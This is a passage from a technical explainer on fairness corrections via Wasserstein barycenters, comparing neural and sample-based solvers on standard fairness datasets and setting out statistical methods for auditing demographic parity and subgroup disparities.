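$$g(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,G_{s'}\big(G_s^{-1}(x)\big).$$

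This looks like the one-dimensional formula, with the noise taking the place of the rank. If the flow fits every group exactly, every group has the same noise distribution, so parity holds even if the tuples are poor. A poor fit breaks parity, and yes-or-no features are hard to fit because they have no density.

### One network for every choice of weights

All these methods must be retrained if the analyst changes the weights. Eduardo Fernandes Montesuma's *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (September 2026) introduced BaryFM, which takes the weights $p$ as an input. An employer can train the model once and then compare population shares, equal weights and complete levelling up.

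BaryFM uses a single network with two outputs, a potential $f_s$ and a velocity $w$. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw random weights $p$ and a batch of people from every group. Average the first member of each batch, then the second, and so on, to get rough target points.
2. Match the target points softly to each group, with closer people and people with a higher potential counting more. Replace each target point with the weighted average of its matches, once or several times.
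3. Update the potential to increase $\sum_s p_s\,\mathbb{E}[f_s(X_s)+f_s^{\varepsilon}(\bar X)]$, where $\bar X$ is a random target point and
$$f_s^{\varepsilon}(\bar x)=-\varepsilon\log\mathbb{E}\exp\left(\frac{f_s(X_s)-\|X_s-\bar x\|^2}{\varepsilon}\right).$$
This is the dual of entropic transport between the group and the target points.
4. Draw a person $z_0$ and a matching target $z_1$, choose a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and set $z_t=(1-t)z_0+tz_1$. Update the velocity to reduce $\|w(z_t,t,s,p)-(z_1-z_0)\|^2$.

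The last step, called flow matching, trains a network to predict the velocity that moves a person's features to their target. For a person at 40 with a target of 50, the network should predict a velocity of 10 everywhere along the path. To correct a new person's features, the analyst starts from them and follows the predicted velocity in, say, 100 small steps.

When the paths of several pairs cross at the same point and time, the network learns their average velocity. If the learned velocities are exact, the flow still carries each group to the target distribution, so parity holds. But the target is only approximate. Montesuma acknowledges that small batches and the entropy penalty bias it, and that its distance from the true barycenter needs further analysis. The small steps and the limited number of target updates add more error.

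BaryFM's use of a single network also helps when there are many groups. For 32 groups, Fan and colleagues' method would need 65 networks, most of them trained on only one group's data. BaryFM's network is trained on data from all the groups, although groups of 312 people are still small for a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

### Tests with a known barycenter

Measuring a solver's error requires distributions whose barycenter is known. Most tests use a location-scatter family, for which the affine formulas are exact. The usual score is the squared Wasserstein distance from the computed barycenter to the true one, expressed as a percentage of the true barycenter's total variance. Putting all the mass at the true barycenter's mean scores 100%.

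Korotin and colleagues compared four methods in 2021 on four Gaussian groups in up to 256 dimensions.

| Error (%) by dimension | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 movable points | 0.70 | 3.87 | 14.08 | 21.33 |
| Dual with a regularisation penalty | 0.99 | 22.23 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Convex networks, three-level loss (Fan) | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| Convex networks, single loss (Korotin 2021) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

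The figures for the three dual methods are upper bounds based on the errors in the maps, while those for movable points are lower bounds because they are based only on means and covariances. The two convex methods were nearly equal, at 1.5%, with 20 groups in 128 dimensions. They were also comparable in Fan and colleagues' own test on three Gaussian groups.

Even an error of 0.83% allows maps that miss their targets by a root-mean-square distance of 9% of the barycenter's overall spread, which can change decisions near a cut-off. These problems are also easy, since the correct maps are affine and the iteration for covariance matrices solves them almost exactly.

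Korotin and colleagues (2022) construct a harder test by starting from the barycenter. They choose a distribution and several transport maps whose weighted average leaves every point where it is. Applying each map to the distribution gives one group, and the original distribution is the groups' barycenter. In one dimension, for example, the maps $x+\tfrac12\sin x$ and $x-\tfrac12\sin x$ work for equal weights because both are increasing and they average to $x$.

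Korotin and colleagues used photographs of celebrities as the barycenter and distorted them with three nonlinear maps. This produced three groups of about 67,000 images, each described by 12,288 numbers. They scored the results by FID, which compares features that a standard image network extracts. Lower scores are better.

| FID after mapping each group to the barycenter | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
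|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the mean only | 90.5 | 75.5 | 88.8 |
| Convex networks, three-level loss | 67.4 | 62.4 | 319.6 |
| Learned fixed point | 49.3 | 46.9 | 61.5 |

The learned fixed-point method performed best for every group. For group 3, the convex networks did much worse than shifting the mean, so a solver can work for most groups and fail badly for one. Most of the paper's experiments ran only once because training took so long, so chance may explain part of the difference.

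Montesuma tested BaryFM on three spiral-shaped groups in the plane, across all possible weights. It was about as accurate as the gradient flow and produced each barycenter about 10,000 times as fast, not counting training time. However, the accuracy score compared only means and covariances, and results in two dimensions are weak evidence of performance in 20.

He also compared many solvers on combining three posterior distributions from a model of wine data, measuring error against the posterior from the full data rather than the barycenter. In the version with similar groups, errors were 8.4% for BaryFM and for the normalizing flow, 8.5% for neural optimal transport, 11.6% for the single-loss convex networks, 12.8% for the learned fixed point, 15.7% for the three-level convex networks and 20.4% for the gradient flow. The newer neural methods did best. Unequal weights reduced BaryFM's error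 to 7.7%, so even an exact solver with equal weights would probably have some error by this measure.

### BaryFM's fairness experiment

Montesuma's fairness experiment repairs features on four data sets.

| Data | People or records | Favourable outcome | Groups and their rates of that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Men 31%, women 11% |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | No reoffending within two years | White 61%, African American 48% |
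| Credit | 30,000 | No default | Women 79%, men 76% |
| NLSY, a survey of young Americans | 209,863 | Income at or above the median | Non-Black men 58%, Black men 50%, non-Black women 45%, Black women 43% |

Montesuma used each solver to move all groups to their barycenter, then trained a logistic regression on the repaired features. He weighted the groups equally. On the Adult dataset, where 67.5% of people are men, this makes the mean squared distance the features move about 14% larger than weighting by population share would.

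The next table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the disparate impact ratio. NLSY has four groups, so its ratio is an average over the three less favoured ones.

| Data | No repair | Movable points | Gradient flow | BaryFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.8, 0.509 | 78.8, 1.019 | 78.7, 1.030 | 79.7, 1.013 |
| COMPAS | 69.2, 0.662 | 67.0, 1.013 | 65.9, 0.981 | 67.6, 1.023 |
| Credit | 80.8, 0.974 | 80.0, 0.998 | 77.0, 0.990 | 80.8, 0.992 |
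| NLSY | 83.7, 0.840 | 81.3, 0.960 | 81.0, 0.998 | 82.4, 1.001 |

BaryFM brought the average ratio within 3% of the target on every data set and lost less accuracy than either sample-based method. But its ratio on Adult had a standard deviation of 0.168 across runs, compared with 0.013 for movable points. A single run could easily give 0.85 or 1.18, so an employer who trains the network once can't rely on the average of 1.013. Averaging over groups in NLSY can also hide disparities, since ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 average to 1.

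Most of the other solvers left larger gaps. Besides the designs above, they included Gaussian mixtures, two methods based on Schrödinger bridges (random paths between distributions), a version of Fan and colleagues' networks that takes the weights as an input, and a "relaxed" version of neural optimal transport that does not have to match every member of a group.

| Solver | Adult ratio | COMPAS accuracy, ratio | NLSY accuracy, ratio |
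|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.599 | 67.3, 1.047 | 83.6, 0.881 |
| Convex networks, three-level loss | 0.499 | 61.7, 1.505 | 74.6, 0.944 |
| Same, with weights as an input | 0.357 | 68.4, 0.692 | 81.9, 0.754 |
| Convex networks, single loss | 1.142 | 67.2, 0.967 | 83.2, 0.936 |
| Learned fixed point | 0.859 | 68.2, 0.862 | 81.7, 1.001 |
| Neural optimal transport | 1.074 | 68.1, 0.916 | 82.3, 1.014 |
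| Same, relaxed | 0.780 | 68.1, 0.853 | 83.0, 0.947 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.652 | 67.4, 0.871 | 83.1, 0.942 |
| Schrödinger bridge (2023) | 0.830 | 66.2, 0.759 | 79.9, 0.877 |
| Schrödinger bridge (2025) | 0.898 | 66.5, 0.920 | 80.5, 0.984 |

Montesuma concludes that sample-based solvers are fairer but less accurate, while neural solvers tend to preserve accuracy but leave a residual gap. The Adult results fit this pattern well, but some others do not. On NLSY, the learned fixed point and neural optimal transport came closer to a ratio of 1 than movable points did, and were also more accurate. On COMPAS, the three-level convex networks did badly on both fairness and accuracy.

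The pattern probably arises because the methods make different kinds of error. A sample-based solver matches every group to the same list of points, which leaves little disparity in the sample, but its entropy penalty can pull those points together and erase information about the outcome. In the spiral test, the gradient flow's barycenters were visibly too narrow. A network whose maps move people too little preserves more of the original features, including some of the differences between groups, so its higher accuracy may come partly from incomplete repair.

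With BaryFM, an analyst can observe this trade-off directly by stopping the flow early. As the features moved towards the barycenter, the ratio generally approached 1 and accuracy fell.

The comparison also somewhat favours BaryFM, because Montesuma tried six settings and reported the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on these same data sets. He did not report how far each solver's result was from the exact barycenter. For COMPAS, he could have computed the exact barycenter with ordinary transport, since there are only about 6.7 million distances between its two groups.

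### Why these results do not contradict NP-hardness

The hardness theorem applies to algorithms that guarantee accuracy on all data, and none of the neural methods offers such a guarantee. The dual objective is concave in the potentials, so every local maximum is global. But training adjusts the network parameters, and the objective need not be concave in those, so training can get stuck. Finding the lowest-cost destination exactly can also be hard when the potential is a flexible function of many coordinates.

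The successful tests differ greatly from the hard cases. They have at most 20 groups, and the tests with known barycenters create the groups by applying smooth maps to a single distribution. A network can learn such a map from part of the data because the map moves nearby people in similar ways. The data that encode cliques are nearly equidistant, so one person's best match gives little information about anyone else's.

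The earlier clique example also needed an accuracy of about three parts in a million, whereas the best networks in the Gaussian tests had errors of up to about 1% of the barycenter's variance. That may be accurate enough for fair prediction, but not for solving the clique problem.

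## Checking that the result is fair and accurate

An audit needs data from people whose data was not used to train the base predictor or fit the maps. A correction can give exact parity in the sample used to fit it and still fail for everyone else. For example, the method of Li and colleagues applies the exact transport map to people in the sample but a kernel regression to new people, so an audit on the sample would not test the kernel regression.

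The audit tests parity before accuracy, because a map that doesn't give every group the same distribution of predictions can have a lower prediction error than one that does.

### Comparing the groups' distributions

For single-number predictions, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.05 means that no cut-off can separate two groups' acceptance rates by more than five percentage points.

The disparate impact ratio describes only one cut-off. For example, the two earlier groups both have a mean predicted salary of 50,000, but their standard deviations are 5,000 and 15,000.

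| Cut-off | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 1.31 |
| 50,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 0.09 |

An auditor who checked only the middle cut-off would find a ratio of 1, which satisfies American regulators' four-fifths rule, where a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.24, and the gap reaches this size at cut-offs near 42,000 and 58,000. The earlier tests of feature repair on classification data also measured disparity by this ratio, so a result near 1 in those tests does not show that the repaired features had the same distribution in every group.

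For vectors, the auditor needs a distance between joint distributions. The Wasserstein distance is in the same units as the predictions, which makes it easy to interpret. The usual kernel distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar people are within groups and between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),\qquad k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{h^2}\right).$$

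Here $X$ and $X'$ are random members of one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random members of the other. The result is zero only if the distributions are the same, but its size depends on the bandwidth $h$ and can't be read directly as a difference in salaries or grades.

### Why the measured distance is never zero

Two samples from the same population differ by chance, so the Wasserstein distance between them is positive. Suppose half of a population has a predicted salary of 40 thousand and the other half 60 thousand. In two random samples of 100 people, the number of people at 60 thousand will typically differ by five or six. The distance between the samples averages a little over 4 thousand, although the true distance is zero.

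When the number of coordinates $d$ is large, this error shrinks very slowly. The number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ needed to cover a region grows like $\epsilon^{-d}$, so $n$ people leave gaps of about $n^{-1/d}$ between them. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives this explanation and a lower bound of the same order for any population with a density. When $d$ is above 4, the order-2 Wasserstein distance between two samples from one population typically shrinks at the same rate.

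| Dimension | $n^{-1/d}$ for $n=10{,}000$ | People needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 32 times as many |
| 20 | 0.63 | about a million times as many |

The actual distance is this factor times a constant that depends on the population. In 20 dimensions, going from one person to 10,000 reduces the factor by only 37%. (The earlier figure of 1,000 times as many people was for the squared distance.)

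No way of estimating the population's distribution improves on this rate without further assumptions, as *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) explains. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) shows that if the groups differ in only a few directions, searching for those directions gives a much better estimate, but its results suggest that no fast algorithm can achieve this accuracy.

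The error is smaller when the groups differ. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) reports a rate of $n^{-2/d}$ in this case for the order-2 distance in five or more dimensions. With 10,000 people, this factor is 0.025 for $d=5$ and 0.40 for $d=20$. The distance therefore measures a large disparity before the correction more reliably than a small one afterwards.

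The kernel distance has an advantage here, because the error of its estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists it among the distances that need exponentially many samples. With many coordinates, the kernel distance between two different groups can be so small that even a small error hides the difference the auditor wants to detect, which makes the two views easier to reconcile.

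### Random labels as a baseline

A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone would produce:

1. Measure the distance between the groups' corrected predictions.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the people in the audit, leaving the predictions and group sizes unchanged, and measure the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Reject parity at the 5% level if the original distance is among the largest 50 of the 1,000.

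*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a permutation test is exact when the hypothesis is that both groups have the same distribution, which is the hypothesis of demographic parity. The test also works with any distance, including fast approximations. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) notes that entropic transport does not converge to the true transport cost. But shuffled labels produce the same bias, so the comparison remains valid.

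The test can mislead when the hypothesis is weaker, such as that two groups have equal average errors. Suppose a model's errors average zero both in a minority of 100 people and in a majority of 900, with standard deviations of 15 and 5. Shuffling mixes the two groups, so the difference between the shuffled averages has a standard deviation of only 0.7, compared with 1.5 for real samples. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 36% of the time. DiCiccio and colleagues address this by dividing the difference by its standard error, computed from each group's own spread, in the original data and in every shuffle.

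For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, a formula gives the baseline without shuffling. The distance between two large samples of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ from the same population averages about $0.87\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}$. In the data on American communities, Chzhen and colleagues tested on about 300 communities per group, so even exact parity would give a distance of about 0.07. Their corrected random forest had a distance of 0.08, which is hardly distinguishable from parity.

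Some of the paper's other figures are too low to be plausible. The test set for the Portuguese students contained about 195 people, so chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.12, but the paper reports 0.02. On the university data, two competing methods also scored 0.02, where chance would give at least 0.045. The paper describes an ordinary comparison on held-out people, and the distances from such a comparison could not average this low over 30 splits. The low distances in those rows are therefore weak evidence of parity.

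### Recovering group membership

The next check, also recommended earlier for affine repairs, is to train a linear and a flexible classifier to predict each person's group. Both should receive only what the eventual user of the corrected output will receive. If the analyst corrected only the predictions, the original features will still reveal the group, so including them would not test the correction.

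An average error rate of 45% over the two groups means that the total variation distance is at least 0.10, by the earlier formula for the lowest achievable error. The true distance may be larger, because a stronger classifier might find a difference that these classifiers missed. Retraining each classifier on shuffled labels shows how much its error rate differs from 50% by chance.

This check also shows where the groups differ. If a decision tree separates them mainly by one combination of outputs, the analyst knows which part of the map to examine.

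### Comparing the loss of accuracy with the cost of parity

For a base predictor $\hat f$ and its correction $g$, the change in mean squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2-\mathbb{E}(Y-\hat f)^2=\mathbb{E}(\hat f-g)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f)(\hat f-g)\big].$$

The first part is the average squared change in the predictions, which the analyst can measure without knowing any outcomes. It should be close to the smallest average squared change that achieves parity, as computed from the base predictions. A much larger value means the common target is poor. If the value is much smaller, the maps may not be moving each group's predictions all the way to the target, and the parity checks should also fail.

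The second part is zero if the base predictor is the conditional mean. In the earlier example, the model predicts 40 for one group although everyone's conditional mean is 50. The average squared change is 25, but the mean squared error falls by 25, so the second part is −50. A value this far from zero shows that the base predictor makes systematic errors, and improving the predictor will help more than improving the barycenter.

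For long vectors, sampling error also inflates the estimated cost. Repeating the calculation with shuffled group labels gives a rough idea of how much, because the true cost for randomly chosen groups is zero.

### Intersecting subgroups

Checking for fairness gerrymandering means testing many subgroups. Five yes-or-no attributes define 242 subgroups besides the whole population, because each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. If an auditor tests each subgroup at the 5% level, about 12 will fail by chance even when the predictor is fair.

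*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi et al., 2025) compares each subgroup's acceptance rate with everyone else's and computes an interval for the difference. If the subgroup and the rest each contain at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people, the method uses the normal approximation. Otherwise it draws acceptance rates from their posterior under a flat prior and takes the middle 95% of the resulting differences. The predictor fails the test for a subgroup if the interval excludes zero.

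One test compared a fixed limit of 10 percentage points with an interval on the COMPAS and Adult data, using 20 random splits. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in roughly half the splits, while the interval led to the same conclusion in every split. In a large Adult subgroup, the fixed limit missed a small disparity that the interval detected.

Some subgroups are too small to audit. If 30% of the population is rejected, a subgroup of ten needs at least six rejections to show a disadvantage at the 5% level. If half is rejected, it needs at least nine. If 90% is rejected, a subgroup needs at least 35 members to show a disadvantage, even if all of them are rejected. An auditor should report subgroups that are too small as untested, not as fair.

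*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) turns these intervals into a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Suppose a subgroup of 200 people has an acceptance rate of 30%, compared with 40% among 9,800 others. The interval for the gap runs from about 3.6 to 16.4 points, so the excess is 3.6 points. If the subgroup had 50 people and the rates were the same, the interval would include zero, so the excess would be zero. The paper averages the excess over all subgroups, which can hide one badly treated subgroup among many, so the report should also include the largest value.

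Němeček and colleagues search directly for the subgroup with the largest difference between its share of accepted people and its share of rejected people. They call this difference the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy. Finding it is equivalent to training a classifier that may use only rules such as "female and over 60", which an optimisation program does without listing every subgroup. The Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) implements the search and can also check whether the difference for a named subgroup is within a tolerance.

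With $p$ yes-or-no attributes and at least $N$ people in each sample, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2p+\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. For 10,000 accepted and 10,000 rejected people and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.10 with five attributes and 0.19 with 20, even though 20 attributes define about 3.5 billion subgroups.

However, the guarantee is weak for small minorities. If a subgroup makes up 1% of these applicants and every member is rejected, it makes up 0% of the accepted and 2% of the rejected, a discrepancy of only 0.02, which is far below the margin of error. Ferrara and colleagues' interval would detect this disparity, so the search is best for finding large subgroups and the intervals are best for checking small ones.

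To account for testing many subgroups, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle complete sets of attributes among people and record the largest standardised gap each time. A standardised gap in the original data counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

### Errors within groups, and who gains or loses

A predictor can satisfy parity and still be much less accurate for one group. In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) trained models without a fairness correction and compared their average absolute errors by race. Positive figures mean larger errors for the group they call privileged (white people, or people who are neither Black nor Hispanic).

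| Predicted outcome | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk score | 1.0% | −1.4% | 13.9% |
| Income, youth survey | 26.8% | 48.6% | −3.3% |
| Undergraduate grades, law students | −14.1% | −16.3% | −12.8% |

The COMPAS model looks almost fair overall, but less so when women and men are considered separately. However, the test set contained only about 370 women and the table has no confidence intervals, so the 13.9% may partly be due to chance. The income errors are measured in dollars, so they tend to be larger for people with higher incomes.

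An average error also may not show where the errors occur. The income model never predicted more than $150,000 for Black or Hispanic men, or for women who were neither, although some of them earned that much. Germino and colleagues' measure therefore repeatedly compares the best- and worst-predicted subgroups, each time restricting the comparison to outcomes that matter more to the user.

The correction can also affect groups unequally. In the earlier example with a minority of 5%, the average squared change is 361 times as large in the minority as in the majority. Equal barycenter weights would make the two averages equal. Chzhen and Schreuder treat this equality as a separate requirement, and show that one of the parity predictors they consider unsuitable for real use also satisfies it.

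An audit should therefore count the people in each subgroup whose predictions rise, fall or cross the cut-off. In the earlier example with profiles A and B, the correction that doesn't use group membership raises the lower-paid group's average prediction by 3 thousand, but it lowers the predictions of a fifth of that group by 5 thousand each.

### Diagnosing a failure

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
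|---|---|---|
| Parity in the fitting sample but not among new people | Too few people, or poor extension of the maps | Refit with more people, fewer coordinates or a simpler map |
| Parity overall but not in intersecting subgroups | Separate corrections for each attribute | Define one group per combination, or correct in stages within the other attributes |
| Good parity but a large loss of accuracy | A poor common target, a poor base predictor, or a high cost of parity | Compare the squared change with the cost, then improve the target or the predictor, or accept a partial correction |
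| Parity at first but not later | A change in the population or the base predictor | Rebuild the maps from recent people |

To find out why parity fails among new people, the analyst can refit the maps on a quarter, a half and all of the fitting sample. If the disparity on the audit sample keeps falling as the fitting sample grows, more data should help. If it levels off, the problem is more likely to be how the maps extend to new people. With kernel regression, the analyst can test this quickly by changing the bandwidth.

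An analyst can detect a change in the population before the new outcomes are known by comparing this year's base predictions with those in the fitting sample, separately for each group. Shuffling the years instead of the group labels gives a baseline for this comparison. If only the relation between features and outcomes has changed, the base predictions will look the same and parity will still hold, but accuracy will fall. Detecting this loss of accuracy requires new outcomes, which may take years to arrive for a loan or a degree.
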